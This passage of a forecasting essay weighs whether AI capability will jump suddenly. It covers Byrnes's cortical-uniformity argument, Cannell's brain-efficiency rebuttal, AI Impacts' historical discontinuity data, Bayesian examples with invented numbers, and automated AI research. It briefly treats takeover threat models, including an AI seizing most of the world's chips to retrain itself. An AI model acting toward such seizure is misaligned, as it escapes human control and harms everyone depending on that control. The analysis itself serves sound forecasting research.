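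One reader who had modelled the basal ganglia suspected that the transformer already does roughly what the cortex does, and that AI lacks counterparts to the brain's other structures. If so, the natural way to build AGI would be to add those counterparts to a language model. The evidence on cortical uniformity doesn't rule this out, because a uniform cortex could be running an algorithm that engineers already have.

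### An upbringing and a culture

Hanson's point about content also applies here. A newborn's cortex can do very little, so even a perfect copy of its algorithm would need something to learn from. Byrnes accepts this and doesn't expect his superintelligence to know everything on its first day. In his example, a system asked about cryptocurrency, which it had never come across, would spend a day reading and then understand the subject more deeply than any human expert.

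He also argues that brains depend less on existing culture than language models do. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, while a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start to produce it. But the Nicaraguan children needed each other to invent theirs. Their sign language began when new schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and younger children who joined later made it richer. Humans did invent rockets with one brain design, but only after thousands of years of accumulated culture.

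An AI could read most of the results in days, so it would not have to repeat that history. Reading would help less where nobody has written down the answer. A system that wants to learn how to run a factory, or whether a drug works, has to wait for the factory to run or the patients to respond, even if it thinks a hundred times faster. This would slow the AI's effect on the world more than its growth in ability. Software, mathematics and AI research need little outside feedback, and progress in them might be enough for the kind of jump Byrnes has in mind.

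### The argument in late 2026

In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), dated 4 December, Byrnes writes that his main threat model is the same as in 2019. He still thinks the secret of human intelligence is a big learning algorithm centred on the cortex, different from language models and more powerful. He now calls it "uniform-ish", and his 2020 defence of uniformity still carries his own warning about mistakes. In June 2026 he also withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used for the future of language models, and compared them with chess programs, which get better with every version but are never going to take over the world.

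The comparison makes Byrnes's position clearer but harder to test. Chess programs are obviously limited, because they only play chess. Language models now write software, prove theorems and carry out parts of AI research, and their abilities have been growing faster since 2024. Byrnes says that they lack a certain way of figuring things out, especially over long periods, but admits that he finds it tricky to predict from this what future models will or won't do. Each new achievement can then count as one that did not require the missing ability.

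His billion-dollar company is at least a clear test, and language models have not passed it. He also claimed in 2026 that their mathematical results mostly stay within ideas that mathematicians already have, so experts can absorb them quickly. The Riemann proof seems to count against that claim, since nobody has absorbed it yet. But it could still be a very long arrangement of familiar ideas, and mathematicians will have to analyze it to find out. Step (c), that current AI lacks the algorithm or an equivalent, now looks less likely than it did when Byrnes wrote the post, because there are far fewer things that people can do and language models cannot.

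### The step that carries the weight

The argument depends less on cortical uniformity, step (a), than one would expect, because Byrnes could give it up and rely on the whole brain. Step (b), a simple algorithm, matters more, because it is his main reason for expecting so little work at the end. But Greenblatt points out, using language models as his example, that a method with a simple core can still take many years to develop. Step (e), enough computing power, is easily met if Byrnes's estimate is anywhere near right. Step (c), that AI still lacks the algorithm, is necessary but does not produce a jump by itself. AI lacked the transformer until 2017, and its arrival improved translation scores by about one year's worth of progress.

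The jump comes from step (d), the claim that partial versions achieve little, which Byrnes quantifies as 0 to 30 person-years of work. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years without anyone noticing. If the true figure is 3,000, the same team would need 200 years. An industry of 1,500 people could still finish in two years, but it would need investors, who would want to see something that worked. Brain research can't tell us which figure is closer, because animals' brains were useful to them without having to outperform a language model.

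## The argument that the same premise makes a jump unlikely

Byrnes expects a sudden leap because he thinks the cortex runs a simple learning algorithm that AI lacks. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about neuroscience and AI, agrees that the brain is a general learner but thinks AI researchers have already found the same kind of algorithm. He therefore expects further gains to come mostly from computing power and data.

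### A universal learner

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) argues that people learn all their significant mental skills. In his view, genes supply only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. This is nearly the opposite of the evolved modularity hypothesis, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised. That hypothesis holds that the mind is a collection of inherited programs for particular problems, such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate, and that learning mostly adjusts these programs.

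Cannell's universal learner is the whole brain, not just the cortex. In his account, the cortex consists of general-purpose modules, and the basal ganglia learn to route signals between them, so the brain can combine what the modules have learned into longer mental programs. N modules have N² possible routes, so a fully connected controller with one unit per route would need N⁴ connections, or 100 million for 100 modules. Cannell suspects that the brain's controller is much sparser. If he is right about the routing, an engineer would need a counterpart to the basal ganglia as well as the cortex's learning rule.

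Cannell considers the rewired ferrets and two kinds of evidence from people decisive against evolved modularity in the cortex. Some blind people have learned to see crudely with a device that stimulates the tongue, and others find their way by clicking and listening for echoes. Cannell thinks Hebb's rule alone could not produce echolocation, because it requires precise timing across several motor and sensory circuits. Scans show that echolocators process the clicks largely in what is normally visual cortex. But the visual cortex normally locates things in space, so it may be doing much the same task with a different sense.

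A commenter called V_V asked why, if the cortex is so general, each function ends up in nearly the same place in everyone. When engineers train an artificial network several times from different random starting points, its units specialise differently each time. Cannell answered that V1 becomes visual because the eyes' signals arrive there, and that the need to keep connections short gives every function a best location. This explains the primary senses well but is less convincing for language, which is usually in the left hemisphere although the right has similar wiring.

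Another commenter suggested that the experiments only swapped one sense for another, and asked whether motor cortex had ever taken over sensory processing. Cannell could not name a clear case. He also said that different parts of the brain probably use different learning rules, which conflicts with a strict claim that the brain runs a single algorithm. His forecast can still hold, because it assumes only that most of a mind's abilities come from learning and that AI already has learning methods as good as the brain's.

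### Why Cannell expects no hidden leap

In 2015 Cannell sided with Hanson, who had argued that superintelligence would owe its power mainly to content and computing, and only a little to new architecture. This surprised one reader, since Hanson's emphasis on specialised tools sounds more like evolved modularity. But a general learner also has to acquire its content, which takes data and computing. Cannell added, however, that AGI might appear suddenly because both hardware and software were improving so quickly.

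*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) gives the fuller argument against a takeoff lasting hours or days. It relies on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. New technologies start far from the frontier and can improve in every respect at once, while mature ones face trade-offs, such as making a car safer by adding weight that burns more fuel. Cannell thinks the brain is already near the frontier, because evolution refined brains for hundreds of millions of years and produced similar designs in distant lineages, and AI researchers then arrived at large neural networks too. He concludes that a vastly better design is unlikely to exist.

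The two searches were not independent, though. Cannell himself describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain, and researchers who copy a design will end up near it whether or not it is the best one.

Cannell also tries to estimate an upper limit on how fast an AI could improve itself by retraining. He estimates that training a human-level system takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and that all the high-end AI chips in the world in 2023 could do about 10²⁶ a day. If each step beyond human level needs ten times the computing of the last, and human level takes 10²⁶ operations, the next step takes 10²⁷, or ten days on all those chips. But if human level takes 10²⁴, the first two steps together take about a day. Cannell's case therefore also depends on how hard it would be for one AI to seize most of the world's chips and make them work together. The world has many more chips now, which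 shortens all these times. Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like system is also only one-fiftieth of the low end of Cannell's range.

### How close is the brain to its limits?

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. If so, computers could keep getting more energy-efficient long after they matched the brain. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) estimates that closing a millionfold gap would take perhaps two decades of hardware progress, which AI might achieve much faster. If the brain is instead close to the limit, computers that match it will have little room left to improve, and takeoff should be slower.

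The calculation starts from Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k·T·ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs more like 1 eV, and that a signal pays a similar cost for roughly every nanometre of wire it travels along. On these assumptions, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

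*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the forum user DaemonicSigil, disputes both assumptions. It argues that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit reliably, and that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. It estimates that multiplying two eight-bit numbers needs at most 2 × 8 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV by Cannell's method. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, because nobody knows how to build practical ones that recover the energy, and conceded that he should say so more carefully.

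His figures for wires ran into trouble even for conventional equipment. *Brain Efficiency* puts the cost at no less than about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit per millimetre. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), which reports the result of a contest to check Cannell's claims, reproduces a counterexample from a commenter called spxtr. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory deliver 160 billion bits a second. The loss is

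0.906 / (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

per bit per millimetre, about 175 times less than the supposed minimum. Wires on real chips do use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but spxtr puts this down to engineering constraints and not to physics. DaemonicSigil and Byrnes were among the three winners. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, came away much more sceptical of the physics but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

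Even if Cannell were right about energy, that would matter less for takeoff than he suggests. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* describes his claim as being about practical 10-watt computers, and AI companies can use far more power than that. The efficiency of the algorithms that brains learn is more relevant, but *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves it out. Cannell later called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative", and rested it partly on his record of predicting that scaling up neural networks would work. That prediction was good, and its success supports the view that simple learners become powerful with scale, but it isn't evidence that they cannot be much more efficient.

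### Room below the brain

Cannell's argument has a further gap. Let A be the efficiency of current AI at turning computing and data into ability, B the brain's, and L the highest possible. The total room for improvement is

L/A = (L/B) × (B/A).

Showing that the brain is nearly optimal would mean that AI can't become much more efficient than the brain, but it wouldn't establish how far current AI is behind the brain. If the brain is 1,000 times as efficient as current AI, and the limit is 10 times the brain's efficiency, AI could still become 10,000 times as efficient as it is now. Most of that improvement would come from catching up with the brain.

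Cannell's own figures suggest that B/A was large in 2022, at least for language. He estimated that GPT-style models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance, and he attributed the gap mainly to differences in training. He also wrote that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train about 1,000 brain-sized agents in a month or so for roughly $1 million. This is close to Byrnes's scenario, but Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether those secrets are many improvements to deep learning, which would arrive gradually, or one missing algorithm.

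AI may also be able to learn much more efficiently than the brain. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that training could become 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times as efficient as human learning. Human learning leaves room for improvement because people spend little of their lives in focused study, and because evolution had to build brains from living cells by blind search. Forethought calls this a rough note, and the wide range shows how little anyone knows about L. Still, the estimate shows that Cannell's premise of a near-optimal brain is far from settled.

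### Found or not found

In AI Impacts' general version of the dispute, a simple technology may take only a few steps to discover, perhaps just one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a huge gain. Intelligence might be like this, since it evolved relatively quickly, and the thinking needed to play Go might also be enough for a large class of other intellectual work. Deep learning might already be the simple method.

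Whether a simple algorithm makes a jump likely depends on whether people have already found it. If they haven't, finding it might cause a jump, as Byrnes expects. If they have and still lack AGI, they mostly need more hardware, and progress should look more like Cannell's forecast. Evidence that intelligence is simple therefore may not make a jump more likely, because it may also make it more likely that deep learning is the simple method.

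AI Impacts thinks the argument for a jump is weak even if the algorithm has yet to be discovered. Society has invented many simple things but has seen few large jumps, so most simple inventions cannot have caused one. Someone would need a strong reason to think intelligence is simple in a way that no earlier invention was. AI Impacts says it would find the argument compelling if such a reason emerged and if very simple innovations also turned out to have caused jumps that AI Impacts had missed.

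### Counting jumps

When AI Impacts made this reply, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it greatly expanded by 2020, measured 38 trends:

| Largest jump in the trend | Trends | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 | 32% |

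The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so these shares are loose upper limits for technology in general. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 per cent. In a comment, its author supposed that a third of these 12 might meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, or 8 per cent of the 50.

Katja Grace, who led the work, concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. A large, clear jump occurred in about 0.1 per cent of the years in an average trend. At that rate, a trend has about a 2 per cent chance of such a jump in the next 20 years. Yet these jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all progress, and that figure is a better guide to whether a particular level of ability will arrive in a jump.

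Some of the ten events behind the large, clear jumps had little to do with insight. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought building one that big was a good idea. Two others followed surprising discoveries in physics. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress in one step, though they were not clearly cheaper for a given explosive power. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, by 140 years' worth of progress. Theory had seemed to rule this out a few years earlier.

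The best precedent for the jump Byrnes expects is probably the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. That flight then beat the fastest ships by about as much as 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. A brain-like AI could similarly improve for years without competing with language models. However, anyone watching planes could have seen their speed and range increasing, so the jump in the record need not have been a surprise.

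Evidence from AI itself is more favourable to Cannell. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs were never more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. But Grace leaves open whether insights cause jumps more often than routine improvement does. Answering that question would come close to giving AI Impacts what it needs to change its view of simple inventions.

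### A technology that helps to improve itself

People who expect a jump can object that a sufficiently capable AI could design its successor, so base rates from technologies like the *Great Eastern*, which didn't help anyone design a bigger ship, are the wrong comparison. The printing press may be the nearest precedent in the survey, since it spread knowledge that inventors could use. Book production in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and soon began doubling every 43. Grace found that jumps often coincide with such changes in pace, so even a small jump can be a sign of faster progress later.

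AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else. That puts the burden on those who expect an exception, but a loop's strength matters more than how common loops are. Suppose AI's efficiency takes t months to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

t·(1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

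months. Forethought estimates that better software alone could multiply the effective computing power available to AI by about 10¹², or 40 doublings. If the first takes a year and q is 0.8, all 40 take five years. If q is 1.05, they take about 120. Cannell's point about retraining sets a minimum time for each doubling, but in the faster case a minimum of one week would add only about four months.

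A takeoff like this would not require a new cortical algorithm, and it could happen even if Cannell is right that AI already has the right kind of learner. His best response is that the easy improvements run out near the Pareto frontier, which would push q above 1. However, he has not measured how far away the frontier is.

AI Impacts says it would take the feedback argument more seriously given a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if models of the current loop predicted very fast growth. METR's disputed finding that AI-assisted research probably caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic is relevant, but a single speed-up cannot show whether each further improvement will be easier or harder than the last.

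## How far each reading should move a forecast

Byrnes and Cannell both think the brain is mostly a general learner, but only Byrnes expects a sudden jump. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately how likely each reading of the cortex is and how likely a jump would be if that reading were true.

### The cases side by side

The table shows how strongly each main result counts against the specialised-areas reading, and whether it helps decide between a single algorithm and a shared template.

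| Result | Counts against specialised areas? | Single algorithm or shared template? |
|---|---|---|
| The number of neurons under a patch of surface varies up to about fivefold | No | Doesn't help |
| Areas share a circuit layout but differ in quantities | Weakly | Weakly favours a template |
| The auditory cortex of rewired ferrets grew edge detectors in an untidy map | Moderately, for sensory areas | Very weakly favours a template |
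| The visual cortex of people born blind responds to grammar and arithmetic | Fairly strongly, if it really processes them | Doesn't help |
| Auditory areas in deaf cats keep their usual tasks but use sight | No, if areas specialise in tasks | Weakly favours a template |
| The brain's map of the hand survives amputation | No | Doesn't help |
| The right hemisphere takes over language after a stroke at birth | Barely | Doesn't help |
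| A word area can form in the right hemisphere after childhood surgery | Moderately | Doesn't help |
| A boy with early damage on both sides never learned to recognise faces | No, it weakly supports them | Weakly favours a template |
| Changing one protein moves and resizes areas in mice | No | Doesn't help |
| Human areas contain the same broad kinds of cell in different proportions | Weakly | Moderately favours a template |
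| Human brains look like enlarged ape brains with some altered settings | No | Very weakly favours a template |

The result on grammar is probably the most valuable, because grammar is the furthest from what a visual area usually processes. The ferret experiments are better controlled, since the experimenters chose where the signals went, but the two areas involved are similar. Neither result covers the cortex used for planning.

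Few of the results help much in choosing between a single algorithm and a shared template. Both readings predict that tissue can learn a new job. They differ on how much its settings vary, and most experimenters looked only at what the tissue ended up doing. Under Hebb's rule, if activity stays the same, halving the learning rate η doubles the time a connection takes to reach a given strength. If the ferrets' auditory cortex learned at half the speed of visual cortex, researchers recording from adult animals could still have found the same edge-detecting cells. The cell atlases come closest to measuring settings, so they give the most support to a template, though they recorded gene activity and not learning.

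### Overlapping evidence

Some of the results also share alternative explanations, so together they are weaker evidence than the length of the table suggests. Makin and Krakauer think that an area that seems to take on new work is often applying an operation it already had, or responding more strongly to signals it already received. If they are right, the ferret results and much of the evidence from blind people are both weaker. Similarly, an inherited programme that switches on when visual signals arrive would explain the results both from ferrets whose eyes fed the auditory cortex and from animals whose eyes fed the touch cortex.

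The evidence for a template overlaps too. Circuits differ from area to area partly because the mixture of cells differs, so a forecaster who counts both differences in full counts some of the same facts twice. Publication bias may also hide failed swaps, since a laboratory that rewires an animal and finds nothing has less to report than one that finds edge detectors.

Inherited disorders are a more independent source of evidence. If genes laid down a separate circuit for each mental ability, mutations should sometimes remove one ability, such as the use of nouns, from an otherwise healthy person. Such narrow losses mostly follow strokes and injuries, which is some evidence for general learning. But some people have had severe trouble recognising faces all their lives without brain damage, and the problem often runs in families. Together with the case of the boy who never learned faces, this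 suggests that face recognition may be one of the abilities for which genes do more than set up a general learner.

### What neuroscientists think

Two researchers tried to find out what experts think by sending three questions to 135 neuroscientists who had been invited speakers at two Society for Neuroscience conferences, in 2019 and 2021. Six replied, and not all of them answered every question.

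| Question | Chose the answer closer to uniformity | Chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cortex a few simple structures repeated, or does each area have its own building blocks? | 1 | 3 |
| Do genes set only the location, size and general connections of areas, or also how each area processes information? | 4 | 1 |
| Would understanding one area explain almost the whole cortex, or does each area need its own detailed study? | 0 | 6 |

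Most respondents thought that genes do not tell each area of the cortex how to process information, yet all six thought that each area needs its own study. These answers could both be right. Engineers train every layer of a language model with one rule and still have to study each part separately to find out what it has learned. The question about understanding was about what the areas do, but a forecast about AI depends on how they learn.

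One calculation, which assumes that the respondents are a random sample and starts with no view of what experts believe, gives a 19 per cent chance that most of a larger group would choose the answer closer to uniformity on structure, an 88 per cent chance on genes, and a 1 per cent chance on understanding. These figures are far too precise for a survey with a 4 per cent response rate. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and specialists who study one area in detail may be more inclined than others to call areas different. One respondent objected that the questions about structure and genes did not fit a view based on developmental plasticity, in which areas come to differ as the brain grows. Even with this survey, little is known about expert opinion on uniformity, so the survey should hardly change a forecast.

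### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone gives the single-algorithm reading a probability of 0.3, the shared-template reading 0.4 and the specialised-areas reading 0.3. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

This person then hears about the rewired ferrets. They judge that the result had a probability of 0.8 if the cortex runs a single algorithm, 0.8 if it has a shared template, and 0.3 if its areas are specialised. Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight of each reading by the probability of the result under that reading, then divides by the sum of all three products. For the specialised-areas reading, this gives

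(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.09/0.65 ≈ 0.14.

The other two weights rise to 0.37 and 0.49. On Makin and Krakauer's interpretation, the auditory cortex was only detecting signals, which even a specialised area might do with signals from the eye. That makes the result less surprising under the specialised-areas reading, so its probability under that reading might be 0.6 instead of 0.3. The reading would then keep a weight of 0.24.

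The chance of a jump is

P(jump) = Σ P(jump | reading) × P(reading).

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree about the cortex but disagree about AI. Ana thinks nobody has discovered the cortical algorithm. She puts the chance of a jump in AI capability at 0.6 if there is one algorithm to find, 0.4 if there is a template with many settings, and 0.1 if engineers would have to reproduce many specialised circuits. Her numbers stay well below 1 because the algorithm might be hard to find, or partial versions might already be useful.

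Ben thinks AI already has an equivalent of whatever the cortex uses to learn. He puts the chances at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, in the same order. His numbers rise instead of falling because, if the cortex uses only one algorithm and AI already has it, almost nothing is left to discover. AI might still lack something important if the cortex has many specialised parts.

| | Before the ferrets | After the ferrets | After the ferrets, as Makin and Krakauer interpret them |
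|---|---|---|---|
| Single algorithm | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Shared template | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Specialised areas | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Ana's chance of a jump | 37% | 43% | 39% |
| Ben's chance of a jump | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The same experiment raises Ana's forecast by six points and lowers Ben's by half a point. Makin and Krakauer's interpretation shrinks both changes by about two thirds.

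More evidence of the same kind would soon have little effect on Ana's forecast. If she heard of five independent results, each as informative as the ferret result, the weight of the specialised-areas reading would fall to 0.3 per cent, but her forecast would rise only to 48 per cent. Each result is equally probable under the single-algorithm and shared-template readings, so the ratio of their weights stays at 3 to 4 however many such results arrive. If all five results could mislead her for the same reason, she should treat them as little more than one result, and her forecast should stay close to 43 per cent.

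Evidence that distinguishes a single algorithm from a shared template can partly reverse the increase from the ferret results. Suppose Ana, having already taken those results into account, reads the cell atlases and judges that their findings had a probability of 0.3 under a single algorithm, 0.7 under a shared template and 0.5 under specialised areas. Her weights become 0.21, 0.66 and 0.13, and her forecast drops from 43 to 40 per cent, which cancels about half of the earlier increase.

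### Why step (c) matters more

Ana and Ben disagree about step (c), the claim that current AI lacks the cortical algorithm or an equivalent. That disagreement puts their forecasts 33 points apart before they consider the ferret evidence. Even proof that the cortex runs a single algorithm would widen the gap to 58 points, moving Ana from 37 to 60 per cent and Ben from 4 to 2 per cent.

Most people are less certain about step (c) than either of them. If c is the probability that AI lacks the algorithm, then

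P(jump) = c × (Ana's forecast) + (1 − c) × (Ben's forecast).

Someone with c = 0.2 starts with a forecast of 10.6 per cent, and the ferret experiment raises it to 11.5 per cent. If they had instead changed their mind about AI and raised c to 0.4, their forecast would have risen to 17.2 per cent. The experiment raises the forecast at c = 0.2 only because it raises Ana's figure much more than it lowers Ben's. If c is below about 0.07, the fall in Ben's figure outweighs the rise in Ana's, and the experiment lowers the forecast.

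The formula assumes that c is the same under every reading. That is probably wrong, because evidence for a simple, general method also makes it more likely that deep learning is that method. If c is 0.1 under the single-algorithm reading, 0.2 under the shared-template reading and 0.3 under the specialised-areas reading, the average before counting the ferret evidence is still 0.2, but that evidence now raises the chance of a jump only from 9.0 to 9.4 per cent.

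These figures depend on invented inputs, but only quite strange inputs would make the brain evidence matter more than step (c), because someone who thinks AI already has the algorithm has little reason to expect a jump from discovering it. A forecaster would therefore learn more from a thorough search for an important kind of learning that people can do and AI cannot, whether or not it finds one, than from another experiment that rewires an animal's brain.

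### The route through a newly found algorithm

The calculation so far covers only one way for AI to improve very quickly, in which somebody discovers a much better learning algorithm. Uniformity matters here chiefly because it leaves less to discover.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions, because natural selection has heavily optimised most of the information in the human genome. It argues that a language model's design probably reflects far fewer, and concludes that current AI designs are crude. If most of the brain's decisions affect how well it learns, engineers will have to recover them gradually, and Ana's 0.4 for a shared template is much too high.

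But the estimate is better treated as an upper limit, because many of those decisions must concern how to grow and feed living cells, which a computer doesn't have to do. A uniform cortex would also use the same decisions in every area, so engineers would have to recover them only once, whereas with specialised areas they would have to repeat some of the work for each one. This is the strongest reason to think uniformity makes a jump more likely, although even a single circuit could take a very long time to work out.

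The wait might be short. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that the wait exceeds another t years is

T/(T + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. If modern deep learning dates from 2010, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years. But the rule uses only the age of the last advance, not what remains to be found. An advance as important as the transformer need not be the algorithm of the cortex, so these figures are probably too high for Ana's purposes.

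Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about how soon a much better AI method might arrive. One saw no compelling reason to expect it within five or ten years if language models stall, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. Another answered that the price of a human lifetime's computing should fall from $200,000 to around $30,000 within five years, making many more experiments on that scale affordable. This reader still thought that such reasons alone should not put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 per cent. Byrnes guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

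A new algorithm might also arrive without causing a sudden jump in capabilities. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that companies will ignore new methods while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, it predicts, companies would try the proposals they already had, and after a few months of confusion progress would resume from where it had stopped, at roughly the old rate. This is plausible if the new method needs about as much computing as the one it replaces.

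But the same post contains a good reason to doubt this. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up, so the transformer's benefits grew gradually. Developers now have the chips to quickly train a new kind of model as large as a human brain. If the next method's benefits also depend on scale, most of them could arrive at once. Ana can therefore reasonably expect a bigger jump from the next important method than from the transformer, if such a method exists.

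### The route through automated research

AI could also improve very quickly by taking over AI research, even if there is no cortical algorithm to find. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the resulting feedback loop could make progress extremely fast without additional chips.

Eth and Davidson cite evidence on how much past research effort has improved algorithms, and conclude that the loop could keep going even as improvements become harder to find. They also consider two possible bottlenecks: training a new system from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of computing. They find possible ways around both, but these are weaker evidence than observing the loop in practice would be.

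This argument doesn't depend on the cortex being uniform. Automated researchers could improve data, hardware use and many small parts of a training method, whether or not the result resembled a brain. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that progress depends on recovering a very large number of design decisions. If so, a single great discovery would be less likely, but a million automated researchers would still have plenty of work to do.

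Automated research need not cause a jump either, because AI's contribution may grow gradually. A jump would require a threshold at which AI goes from being able to do almost nothing to improve itself to being able to do a great deal. So far, the acceleration at the leading companies looks more gradual than that.

Even if AI progress is steady, outsiders could see a sudden jump. A company can use a new system for its own research immediately, because its staff know that work and have no customers to persuade, but turning it into a product for hospitals or law firms takes longer. If a company kept several generations of AI to itself and then released the latest, public measures of AI progress would rise suddenly.

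On this route, uniformity could affect how soon an AI that becomes excellent at research also becomes excellent at most other work. If one method can learn almost anything, the other abilities will probably follow soon, as Byrnes expects. If different abilities need different machinery, AI could advance quickly in programming and mathematics while lagging at work such as running a factory. But the range of things one language model can do is more direct evidence on this question than anything about the cortex.

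A uniform cortex would also leave automated researchers with less to discover. They might then find its algorithm themselves, which would combine the two routes. The resulting jump would probably be smaller than the one Byrnes has in mind, because AI would already be improving quickly by then.

The two routes would give different amounts of warning. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to remain obscure and unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence, whereas automated research should first show up as faster improvement in companies' models. A government that watched only the largest data centres would have a reasonable chance of noticing automated research but could easily miss a small group with a new algorithm.

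One last set of invented numbers puts the routes together. Take the forecaster with c = 0.2, who began with a 10.6 per cent chance of a jump from a new algorithm. Suppose that they also see a 40 per cent chance that automated research will bring a fast takeoff, that any jump from a new algorithm would bring one too, and that the two routes are independent. Their total chance of a fast takeoff is

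1 − (1 − 0.106) × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 46.4%.

If c stays fixed, the ferret evidence raises the total to 46.9 per cent. Raising the estimate for automated research from 40 to 50 per cent would instead raise the total to 55.3 per cent. Someone who mainly wants to know whether takeoff will be fast should therefore spend most of their effort investigating whether automated research can keep speeding itself up.
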